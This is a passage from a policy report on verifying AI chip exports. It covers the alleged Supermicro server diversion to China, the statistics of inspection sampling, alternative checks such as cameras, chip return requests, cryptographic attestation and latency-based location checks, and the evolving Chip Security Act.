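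The 59 per cent is the share of weapons not counted on time; the Inspector General did not examine whether anybody had diverted them. When more than half the entries are overdue, a stolen missile looks the same on the list as one that nobody has counted yet. Chip inventories should be more reliable, because data centres are far easier to visit than a front line. But a company secretly selling its chips has no good reason to cooperate, unlike Ukraine's government, which wanted more American weapons.

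### The Supermicro case

On 19 March 2026, prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed an indictment of three men connected to Supermicro, a server maker in California. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder, director and senior vice president. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang worked in its Taiwan office. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was a contractor whom prosecutors call a "fixer". The three were charged with conspiring to violate export controls, smuggle goods and defraud the United States.

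The Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes an alleged scheme that depended on an intermediary in South-East Asia, which the indictment calls Company-1. Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang directed its executives to order servers containing Nvidia chips, supposedly for the company's own use. Many of the servers went from the United States to Supermicro's facilities in Taiwan and then to Company-1, which had them repacked and sent to China. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and prosecutors say that at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

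Supermicro's compliance staff noticed the growing orders, put shipments on hold and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly got the holds lifted. Chang is also accused of arranging a "friendly" auditor and helping to produce false leases that made it seem Company-1 had enough data-centre space for its purchases.

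Two inspections followed, one by Supermicro in August 2025 and one by the Commerce Department that December. Prosecutors allege that the defendants prepared for both by putting non-working replicas with matching labels where the real servers should have been.

The December inspection came about seven months after the big shipments of April and May. The Justice Department says the replicas were meant to pass the inspection, but has not said whether they did. The evidence it has described is surveillance footage and the defendants' encrypted messages. BIS had suspicions before the indictment, since it had put a hold on Supermicro's shipments to Company-1, according to Epoch AI.

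| Party | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Liaw | Pleaded not guilty on 1 April; trial due in March 2027 |
| Sun | Pleaded guilty on 8 October to four counts; sentencing due in September 2027 |
| Chang | Has not appeared in court |
| Supermicro | Not a defendant |

Sun's plea is a conviction on the three original conspiracy counts and a fourth count of conspiracy to obstruct justice (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). It does not establish the guilt of Liaw, who denies the charges, or of Chang (Constantin, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). The account of the inspections still comes from the indictment, and no jury has tested it.

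Liaw's trial was due in November 2026, but Gerut (2026) reported in *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* that it was moved after his lawyer revealed that a grand jury had subpoenaed Supermicro. An inquiry led by the company's independent directors found no evidence that current senior managers had known of the scheme, though the company published few details. Supermicro dismissed some sales, technical support and business development staff for breaking company rules. In a separate investigation, Taiwanese authorities detained four Supermicro employees for questioning in July.

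If the allegations are true, Company-1's electricity supply would have been a better clue than the serial numbers. Epoch AI estimates that $2.5 billion would have bought around 80,000 accelerators. At 700 watts each, they would draw 56 megawatts before cooling, roughly what a small city uses. Prosecutors allege that Company-1 had nowhere to store or run so many servers. An electricity bill or a visit to the substation would have raised doubts without anybody opening a box. A supplier could have asked for the bill before the second large order.

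### How many chips to check

An inspector does not have to examine every chip in a large data centre. If a share *p* of the listed chips is missing and the inspector checks *n* at random, the chance that all *n* are present is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If 5 per cent are missing, 59 checks give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing chip, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05.

| Share of chips missing | Random checks for a 95% chance of finding a gap | Missing chips in a fleet of 100,000 |
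|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 10,000 |
| 5% | 59 | 5,000 |
| 1% | 299 | 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 100 |

The number of chips an inspector needs to check depends on the share missing and hardly at all on the size of the fleet. If 5% are missing, 59 random checks give about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip, whether the fleet has 10,000 chips or a million. In a small fleet, the inspector has to check a larger share. If a company has 100 chips and five are gone, the inspector has to check 45 of them for the same assurance.

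If an inspector checks a sample of 59 chips and finds them all, the inspector can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 5 per cent of the fleet is missing. The sample could still miss a substantial theft. If 1,000 chips had gone from a fleet of 100,000, a sample of 59 would miss the loss 55 per cent of the time, and 1,000 H100s are more than enough to exceed the threshold in the November 2026 export rule.

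Sampling is also harder because chips are grouped in servers. Eight H100s share a server, and a smuggler would normally take all eight. If whole servers are missing, an inspector who reads all 472 chips in 59 random servers is no more likely to find a gap than one who reads a single chip in each. Reading one chip in each of 472 servers would take much longer but provide much stronger evidence.

### What the arithmetic assumes

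These odds require a correct list, a truly random draw, and items that are what they appear to be.

An inspector who samples chips from export filings would miss any that a data centre had bought second-hand, because they would not be on the list. Wrong entries on a list also cause false alarms. In the previous section's hypothetical registry of 100,000 chips, about 2,700 entries named the wrong current holder after three years of ordinary carelessness. A random sample of 59 chips from that registry would include at least one mismatch about 80 per cent of the time, even if nobody had smuggled anything. BIS would then need staff to work out which mismatches were innocent.

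The inspected company must not influence which items are sampled. L-3's suppliers chose which memory chips to send for testing. A data centre could influence the sample less openly, for example by saying that a hall is closed for maintenance or that a customer's contract forbids access to certain racks. An inspector should pick from the full list on arrival and count each refusal as a gap until the company resolves it. Advance notice also weakens the sample, since a company with two sites can move servers from one to the other. Inspectors can guard against that by visiting both sites on the same day.

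Checking more servers may not help if replicas can pass for real ones. Suppose 5 per cent of the servers are replicas and an inspector recognizes half of the replicas examined. Each check then has a 2.5 per cent chance of exposing the fraud, and the inspector needs 119 checks for a 95 per cent chance of exposing it, compared with 59 if every replica were recognizable. If the inspector recognizes none, no number of checks is enough. The Supermicro allegations are a case of this kind. Even if only half of Company-1's servers had been missing, five random checks would have had a 97 per cent chance of revealing it, provided the inspectors could tell replicas from real servers.

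Avellar and Grunewald conclude from the case that inspectors should check the credentials of the people who meet them against names submitted beforehand, look for signs of label tampering, and confirm that the equipment works. They suggest screening by serial number, then using cryptography to verify the identity of powered-on chips. This is hard to do with boxed servers, so inspectors might reasonably treat a warehouse full of unopened AI servers as a warning sign. Accelerators lose value quickly, and few honest buyers leave a billion dollars' worth in storage for months.

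### Alternatives to sending an officer

Avellar and Grunewald looked for methods that BIS could introduce within about a year. They did not estimate most of the costs in dollars, and their effectiveness ratings are judgments. The table's last column is an inference from how each method works.

| Method | Effectiveness | Intrusiveness | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | High | High | Officers' time and travel |
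| Document tracing | Low | Low | Collecting records; software can do much of the reading |
| Fixed video cameras | Medium | Moderate, during installation | Cameras at each site |
| Live video walkthrough | Medium | Moderate | Staff time at both ends |
| Random return requests | High | Moderate | Shipping, spare chips and secure storage |

Avellar and Grunewald give on-site inspections a high rating, which they reserve for methods that even state-backed buyers would find hard to evade. That looks generous after the Supermicro indictment. The rating is fair only if inspectors test the equipment instead of just reading its labels.

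*Document tracing* is cheap and needs no site access, but it relies on records that a dishonest company can fabricate. Company-1 allegedly had purchase orders, leases and correspondence that were all consistent with one another. Tracing is more useful when the documents come from a company with no stake in the sale, such as an airline or electricity supplier, because a smuggler would have to corrupt that company too.

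*Remote video* checks can take the form of a walkthrough, in which an auditor directs an employee with a camera, asking to see a particular rack or having the employee hold up a code to show that the picture is live. A smuggler could fake the picture with software that generates convincing video in real time, but may not need to. Replicas that could fool a person in the room would also fool that person watching a screen, who cannot touch the equipment or hear whether it is running.

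Fixed cameras are better against replicas because they record for months, so a company would have to swap real servers for copies on camera. Nuclear inspectors already use cameras in tamper-indicating housings. Avellar and Grunewald suggest placing each camera within view of another and storing a cryptographic key in its hardware, so that auditors know which device sent the footage. They note that the kind of camera nuclear inspectors use is not sold commercially. Data centre operators will object to the intrusion, especially those whose customers pay for secrecy. Cameras also cover only the halls where they are installed.

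Nuclear inspections also show the risk of checking only what people declare. In the 1980s, International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors concentrated on the sites Iraq had reported and missed a secret weapons programme. The agency later began to judge each country on a wider range of information. BIS could likewise visit every declared data centre in Malaysia and learn nothing about an undeclared one.

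### Asking for the chip back

In a *random return request*, the chip goes to the inspectors. BIS picks a serial number and tells the holder to send that chip to an American embassy, consulate or trade office within, say, 24 to 48 hours. Staff there confirm its identity and send it back. If the chip does not arrive, BIS investigates. The idea goes back to a 2023 paper by Fist and Grunewald.

Its main strength is that BIS receives the chip itself. The holder cannot choose which chip to show, steer an inspector or stage a room. BIS can also sample across a whole country. If it had an accurate list of every controlled chip in Malaysia and 1 per cent of them were missing, requesting 299 would give it a 95 per cent chance of finding a gap, however many companies held the chips. Officers would need to visit a data centre only if a chip failed to arrive.

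The burden on data centres would be small only for large fleets. Avellar and Grunewald argue that it would be small because technicians already replace failed chips, but the relative increase in work depends on how many they replace. An operator with 100,000 chips already replaces about 450 a year, so 59 requests would add 13 per cent to the work. An operator with 10,000 chips replaces about 45, so the same 59 requests would more than double its work. Sampling by country would avoid this problem by spreading the requests more thinly.

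Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS lend a spare chip while the original is away. At about $30,000 each, 59 spares would cost roughly $1.8 million, and BIS could reuse them. Each loan would add two handovers to the registry, and a mistake in either would create the kind of gap that BIS requested the chip to find. A technician can take a single H100 off its baseboard, but some boards in the newer Blackwell systems carry two accelerators and another processor, so a request for one chip may take a larger piece of the machine out of service.

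A smuggler who still controls a diverted chip could meet the one-day deadline, because a flight from Hong Kong to Singapore takes about four hours. The test works much better once the chip has been resold, because the smuggler would then have to persuade a customer in Shenzhen to dismantle a server and give up part of it within a day. A shorter deadline would help, but honest companies whose technician was on holiday would also fail the test.

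The most serious objection is that return requests need a registry of serial numbers and current holders, which BIS does not have. If the registry missed a lawful transfer to another company, or a failed chip's return to Nvidia under warranty, the request would go to someone who no longer had the chip. A smuggler could falsely claim either. Embassies would also need secure storage and staff who could recognize a replica or a chip with a borrowed serial number. Avellar and Grunewald propose starting in a few places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

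### Private auditors

BIS could have private firms do many of these checks. In a separate report for IAPS, Onni Aarne and Grunewald propose that BIS accredit auditors to inspect sites, trace documents and review whether exporters had screened their customers. No such accreditation exists yet. It would let inspections increase without an equal increase in BIS's staff, and exporters and their customers would probably bear the cost. An auditor's visit is as intrusive for the data centre as an officer's, though a local firm may be more welcome than an American official.

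The best objection is that auditors depend on the companies that pay them. An auditor may lose a client by reporting a missing server and probably loses nothing by overlooking it. Chang allegedly found a friendly auditor for Company-1, which would be an extreme case of this problem. Paying customers have also received poor checks with no hint of corruption, as BAE did when it had the P-8A chips screened.

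A careful audit can miss diversion if it covers too few transactions. In 2024, a Supermicro board member led a review of 11 export transactions that found no evidence of attempts to evade the controls, Gerut reported. According to prosecutors, the diversion was under way at the time. If one in ten of the company's export transactions had involved diversion, a random sample of 11 would have included none of them 31 per cent of the time. At one in twenty, that chance rises to 57 per cent. The review therefore gave the company little assurance, even if its directors conducted it honestly.

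Chip makers' own visits also have a mixed record. According to a report cited by Epoch AI, a smuggling broker identified only as "William" arranged a $120 million order, large enough to require an inspection by Nvidia staff. Epoch AI still counts the order's 2,400 chips among those allegedly smuggled.

BIS could reduce auditors' dependence on their clients by choosing the auditor itself and paying from a fund that all exporters pay into. It could also send its own officers to repeat a random selection of audits without warning. If each audit had a one in ten chance of being repeated, an auditor who approved 20 false inventories would have an 88 per cent chance of having at least one of those audits repeated. The penalty would have to be loss of accreditation, because auditors could build a fine into the price of a favourable report.

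### Chips in the right place with the wrong user

All these methods establish where a chip is, but since November 2026 BIS has also needed to know who is using it over the internet. A data centre could have every H100 in the right rack, pass any inspection, and still break the new rule by renting too many of them to a company with a parent in Shenzhen.

Avellar and Grunewald, writing before the rule took effect, describe a check that fits this case. An auditor would compare a cloud provider's billing records, allocation logs and usage figures to work out how much computing each customer had received. The November threshold depends on capacity rather than total calculations, so the allocation logs would matter most. Electricity use offers a rough cross-check, because if a hall draws full power while the logs show it half empty, it has an unrecorded user.

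The provider would have to reveal who its customers are and how much they buy, which is some of its most sensitive information. Avellar and Grunewald suggest auditing only large customers and having providers share information, as banks do to detect fraud. Without sharing, a customer could rent 400 H100s from each of two unconnected data centres, and neither auditor would see a customer above the threshold of roughly 760. The auditor would also have to establish who owns each customer, and a shell company can mislead a cloud provider as easily as it can mislead a server builder.

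## Can a chip prove its own identity and location?

An AI accelerator can prove which chip it is and, while it is switched on and connected to a network, show roughly where it is, but it cannot show who owns it. Both abilities depend on a secret key inside the chip. Ordinary military parts have no such key, so defence buyers had to rely on printed marks, which counterfeiters can sand off and replace. The replica servers in the Supermicro case allegedly carried copied labels.

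### Marks on the outside

In 2012, the Defense Logistics Agency began requiring its microcircuit suppliers to use a mark that would be harder to copy, an ink containing plant DNA rearranged into a unique sequence. A single company, Applied DNA Sciences of New York, supplied the technology. An inspector could find the mark with a special light and send a swab to a laboratory, which would read the sequence and identify who had applied it.

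The agency offered to reimburse suppliers for at least part of the cost, but many in the industry still objected. Suppliers had to deal with Applied DNA Sciences or one of its licensees, which created a fixed cost for firms that sold the agency only a few parts. Critics also disliked depending on a single source.

A more basic objection was that the mark identified the company that applied it, which was often a distributor rather than the maker. If a distributor unknowingly bought 500 recycled chips and marked them, the laboratory would confirm that the DNA was genuine. The mark would still help investigators, because the distributor could not deny having supplied the chips. But they could not use it to trace the earlier owners, whose records were usually the ones missing.

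In late 2014, the agency stopped requiring suppliers to mark microcircuits and began marking them in its own laboratory. After that, the mark showed that the agency had handled the part, a narrower claim but one the agency could vouch for.

### Measuring a chip's age

When a counterfeiter re-marks a used chip, the wear inside it remains. *Silicon Dating* (Williams, Lind and colleagues, 2020) presents a way to measure that wear through the chip's static memory, the fast memory built into most processors.

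Each cell of static memory starts as a 0 or a 1 depending on which of its two halves is stronger when the power comes on. In a new chip, tiny manufacturing differences determine the starting value of most cells, and the numbers of 0s and 1s are roughly equal. Use wears down one half more than the other, depending on the value the cell holds, so a cell that has stored a 0 for years becomes more likely to start as a 1. Software tends to store more 0s than 1s, so the memory as a whole drifts toward starting with more 1s.

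The researchers switched chips on 51 times at 20°C to measure how each cell tended to start. They then ran five typical programs on a small Texas Instruments microcontroller, using heat and higher voltage to speed up ageing.

| Simulated age | Accuracy without knowing the software | Accuracy knowing the software |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 72.9% | 82.8% |
| 5 years | 84.1% | 92.0% |

These rates are useful for screening but not for a final ruling. Suppose a delivery of 1,000 chips includes 100 recycled ones, all five years old, and the test misjudges new and recycled chips equally often. At 84.1 per cent accuracy, it would flag 84 recycled chips and about 143 new ones, so nearly two-thirds of the flagged chips would be new.

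Most other methods depend on steps the maker took at the factory. The maker can build in a "silicon odometer", a circuit that ages predictably, but few chips have one. Alternatively, it can measure two properties of each new chip, one that changes with age and one that does not, and keep both results in a database. A buyer can then use the stable property to identify the chip and the changing one to estimate its wear. Methods that need neither an odometer nor a database tend to be slow and expensive, and may destroy the chip.

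Silicon Dating requires data on how new chips of the same type behave, but not a record of each chip. Williams and colleagues collected this data by measuring 18 microcontrollers of one type, six of another and two of a third. A buyer of a part that went out of production 20 years ago may struggle to find even two that are certainly unused.

The method may not work as well on an AI accelerator, which has far more memory than the 512 bytes in the microcontroller used for the aging test. A memory cell that spends equal time as a 0 and a 1 does not drift, so the result depends on what the chip was computing. A chip's age is also of limited interest to an export regulator, since selling a used H100 can be legal. The method might help test a claim that a batch of accelerators had sat unopened in a warehouse.

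### How attestation works

Attestation also relies on a record made at the factory, but the record concerns a secret key rather than physical wear. The exchange has four steps.

1. During manufacture, the maker gives the chip a unique private key and records the matching public key. Anyone with the public key can check a signature made with the private key, but cannot produce one.
2. The checker, which may be an inspector's laptop or a distant server, sends the chip a challenge: a long random number that it has never used before.
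3. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends back the signature. The key itself stays inside the chip.
4. The checker tests the signature against the public key on the maker's list.

If the signature matches, the chip with that private key must have signed the number after the checker chose it. Replaying an earlier reply would fail because the earlier challenge was a different number.

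Inspectors would have exposed the replicas in the Supermicro case if they had asked the servers for signed replies, since a non-working copy cannot sign anything. Signed replies would also correct some of the registry errors that repairs cause, because after a baseboard swap the eight new accelerators would reply with eight new identities.

A signature does not show who owns the chip, because a stolen H100 can still sign. The maker's list links the key to a serial number, but only a registry could link that number to the company that should have the chip. The signature also does not show where the chip is, because it can be sent across the world in a fraction of a second.

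### Timing the reply

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server at a known location, called a landmark, sends a challenge to a chip and receives the signed reply 10 milliseconds later, the signal had at most five milliseconds to travel each way, so the chip must be within about 1,000 kilometres of the landmark. The maximum distance in kilometres is about 100 times the round trip in milliseconds.

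The chip is usually much closer than that, because cables do not run in straight lines and network equipment adds delays. Signing also takes time. If it takes at least two milliseconds, a 10-millisecond round trip includes at most eight milliseconds of travel, and the limit falls to 800 kilometres.

The test works better in some countries than others. The table shows how quickly a chip would have to reply to show that it isn't on the Chinese mainland or Hainan, based on approximate straight-line distances to the nearest part of either.

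| Landmark | Distance to China | Reply must arrive within |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 2,000 km | 20 ms |
| Kuala Lumpur | 1,900 km | 19 ms |
| Bangkok | 800 km | 8 ms |
| Hanoi | 140 km | 1.4 ms |

A data centre in southern Malaysia should easily pass a 20-millisecond test from Singapore. In Hanoi, a landmark would have to be very close to the data centre, and the time the chip takes to sign could alone make it fail the test. This is a weakness because C4ADS found restricted chips going to China through Vietnam. Light travels about 50% faster through air than through fibre, so a cautious regulator would cut the time limits in the table by a third.

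A fast reply can show that a chip is near its declared location, but a slow one proves little, because a congested network can delay the reply from a nearby chip. A 60-millisecond reply to a landmark in Singapore only puts the chip within 6,000 kilometres, an area that includes both Malaysia and China. Several landmarks would narrow the area, since the chip has to be within range of all of them.

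Avellar and Grunewald warn that a determined owner could distort the measured times or gain control of a landmark. They suggest partial defences, such as registering each chip to a location and placing many landmarks near high-risk countries.

### What it would cost and what exists

Avellar and Grunewald propose that makers such as Nvidia and AMD update the firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip, and set up the landmarks. BIS would then periodically ask exporters or users to have their chips contact the nearest landmark. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million to develop the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the landmarks. The higher annual figure is only about the price of 400 H100s.

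A rudimentary version already exists for the H100, which is good evidence that the basic measurement works on an existing chip. It is weaker evidence that the method would work across hundreds of data centres with firewalls, or against an owner trying to defeat it.

Nvidia announced its Fleet Intelligence software in December 2025 as an optional tool. The software's location feature works by timing communication with Nvidia's own servers and was due to appear first on Blackwell chips. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarized an MIT Technology Review report, Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the software could indicate which country a chip was in but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling.

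Faisal reported that the software can track processors for US government audits. Nvidia's decision to require it from neoclouds outside the United States matters more than the optional version, because a company diverting chips would not volunteer to use it. But the requirement covers only those neoclouds, not universities, resellers holding stock, or companies that bought their servers second-hand and have no relationship with Nvidia.

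### When a chip does not reply

A chip cannot respond to a location check while it is switched off, as it is when boxed or stored in a warehouse. Location checks therefore miss the journey from the seller to the data centre, when much of the known diversion took place. The servers that Company-1 allegedly sent on to China could not have reported their location along the way.

The lack of replies could still have been a clue. If BIS had required new chips to reply from their declared location within 60 days of delivery, it would have had reason to ask about the April and May 2025 shipments by mid-July, months before the December inspection. Company-1 could have said the servers were still in storage, but BIS could then have told it to switch on a random sample while inspectors watched.

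Chips that have not been smuggled can also fail to reply. Suppose 100,000 chips have to reply once a month. Smugglers have taken 500 of them, which never reply, and another 2,000 are silent because they are broken, in transit or switched off. Only one silent chip in five has been smuggled. If four-fifths of the other silent chips start replying each month, 400 of them would still be silent after one month and 80 after two. The smuggled chips would then make up about 56% of the original silent group that is still not replying after one month, and about 86% after two.

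| Time since the first missed reply | Honest chips still silent | Diverted chips | Diverted share of silent chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 | 500 | 20% |
| One month | 400 | 500 | 56% |
| Two months | 80 | 500 | 86% |

These illustrative numbers suggest that BIS should investigate long silences first. Waiting is risky, though, because two months is plenty of time to move a server. Requiring owners to explain planned shutdowns in advance would also help, because unexplained silences would then stand out sooner.

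Older chips are harder to cover. The H100 prototype suggests that a firmware update could add location checks to chips already in use, but people holding smuggled chips have no reason to install it, and many already manage without Nvidia's support. Location checks would therefore be much more useful for tracking chips sold in the future than for finding those that have already gone missing.

Avellar and Grunewald rate the method's effectiveness as high, the same as on-site inspections. That seems fair for chips that a cooperative company has installed and connected, but too generous for chips in storage, in transit or in the second-hand market.

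### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act would require some form of checking. Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, introduced it in the House on 15 May 2025, and Tom Cotton, a Republican, led the Senate version. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended text 42–0 on 26 March 2026.

The most detailed recent text is the U.S. House amendment that Huizenga offered for the defence bill in June. It would give the Commerce Department one year to require a "chip security mechanism" for data-centre AI chips that anyone exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to allow reliable checks on whether somebody had illegally diverted the chip to a country under a US arms embargo, or to any other country that Commerce named. It could take several forms:

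- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site
- periodic statements by a US company, or another company that Commerce considers reliable, that all its chips are accounted for
- location checks using landmark servers
- any other method that Commerce finds can show with "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip

The "attestations" in the text are company promises, not cryptographic proofs. Commerce could accept them from a US company only if the company kept secure control of its chips through operation, repair and disposal. This would probably spare the largest American cloud providers from location checks. That is a reasonable way to concentrate effort on riskier holders, though the charges against people inside Supermicro suggest that an American company's word is not always enough.

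As worded, the requirement could also apply to second-hand sales. A Malaysian company that resold its H100s to another Malaysian company after the rule took effect would be making an in-country transfer, so the chips would need a mechanism even if they had left the United States years earlier. The seller might be unable to add one to an old chip, in which case an audit would be the practical choice.

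The amendment would not direct Commerce to require a location check that needs physical changes to the hardware, a "kill switch", or a feature that restricts a chip to certain places. Chips inside the United States would be exempt. Commerce could waive the requirements if they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness and other export powers had failed to deal with foreign chips that the rules did not cover. To do so, it would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative analysis.

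The bill has become weaker since 2025. The table compares the original with two later versions, drawing on the June amendment and Rehman's comparison of the first two versions.

| Provision | May 2025 bill | March 2026 committee text | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for requiring mechanisms | 180 days | One year | One year |
| Duty to report chips that fail a check | Required, within 180 days | Required, within one year | Optional |
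| First assessment of stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years | Within two years |
| Stronger mechanisms that Commerce finds appropriate | Commerce must require them | Commerce may require them | Commerce may require them |

The June text also changes how far Commerce would have to go. The March text called for reliable checks "to the maximum extent practicable", but the June text requires them only as far as they are consistent with Commerce's own recommendations to Congress. The department would therefore largely set the standard it had to meet.

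### The route through the defence bill

Supporters have tried to attach the Act to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In July 2025, a draft before the House Rules Committee already listed on-site audits as a possible mechanism. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (Huizenga, 2025) would have added a version of the Act to that year's defence bill, but the Act did not become law.

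The second attempt has gone further. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported in July that the Senate's defence bill was set to include the Act and two other chip bills. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act would restrict chipmaking equipment. Liu Chang, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington, condemned the plan as an arbitrary disruption of global supply chains.

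According to Faisal, Tim Scott's endorsement on 3 December was the last approval supporters needed to add the bills to the package. As of 5 December the Act was still not law. Congress had yet to pass the final package, which could differ from the June text.

### Objections and replies

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster disagrees. According to Newsroom America, he told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had assured him in technical discussions that the company could meet the requirements. They never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm the claim.

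Nvidia's decision to make Fleet Intelligence compulsory for some customers is better evidence than Foster's recollection, since the company is unlikely to require software that doesn't work. But a willing customer's chips are easier to track than those of someone who wants to hide them. The objection would also matter less if Commerce chose audits, which need no new technology.

The security risks that the Center for Cybersecurity Policy raised are harder to answer. Any feature that makes a chip respond to outside messages gives attackers a new target, and some military and research networks have no outside connection at all. Supporters can note that the June amendment would direct Commerce to prioritize reducing confidentiality and cybersecurity risks when it considered stronger mechanisms. The amendment would also let Commerce set different requirements for different regions and companies,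 so an isolated site could have inspections instead. A timing check also need not disclose a chip's address, because a regulator only has to know that the chip is close enough to the landmark to be outside China.

Industry also fears that location checks could lead to remote control of chips. The June text would not direct Commerce to require a kill switch, but Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027. That bill would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, and a system would verify the licence before the chip could connect. Buyers abroad could reasonably see this as a way for the US government to switch off their computers.

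The cost to companies is uncertain. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimated that the bill's mandate on private companies would cost less than $214 million a year. That figure covers only the information that Commerce could demand from companies that don't need an export licence. It leaves out the cost of the security mechanisms themselves, because federal budget rules do not count licence conditions as mandates. The report also estimated that the bill would cost BIS $12 million from 2026 to 2031, enough for about ten more employees, and assumed that very few additional people and companies would be penalised as a result of the bill.

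Supporters argue that the Act could help exporters. Both the House and Senate versions of the 2025 bill presented better detection of smuggling as a reason to allow larger and faster shipments to partner countries. Under the June amendment, Commerce would recommend where it could relax controls on chips with security mechanisms. That could appeal to resellers in Malaysia, who now face extra licensing because of other companies' smuggling, but Commerce would not have to relax anything. FDD Action (2026), the lobbying arm of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, supports the Act on security grounds and describes the United States as in an AI "arms race" with the Chinese Communist Party.

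Rehman, a blogger who favours tighter controls and has no legal training, thinks the bill is too weak. Her best point is that it calls for "periodic" audits but doesn't require them to be random or unannounced, so a dishonest company would have time to prepare. She also calculates that, under the later versions of the bill, stronger mechanisms might not become compulsory until about four years after the Act passed. Commerce could act before the deadlines and make its audits unannounced without any change to the bill.
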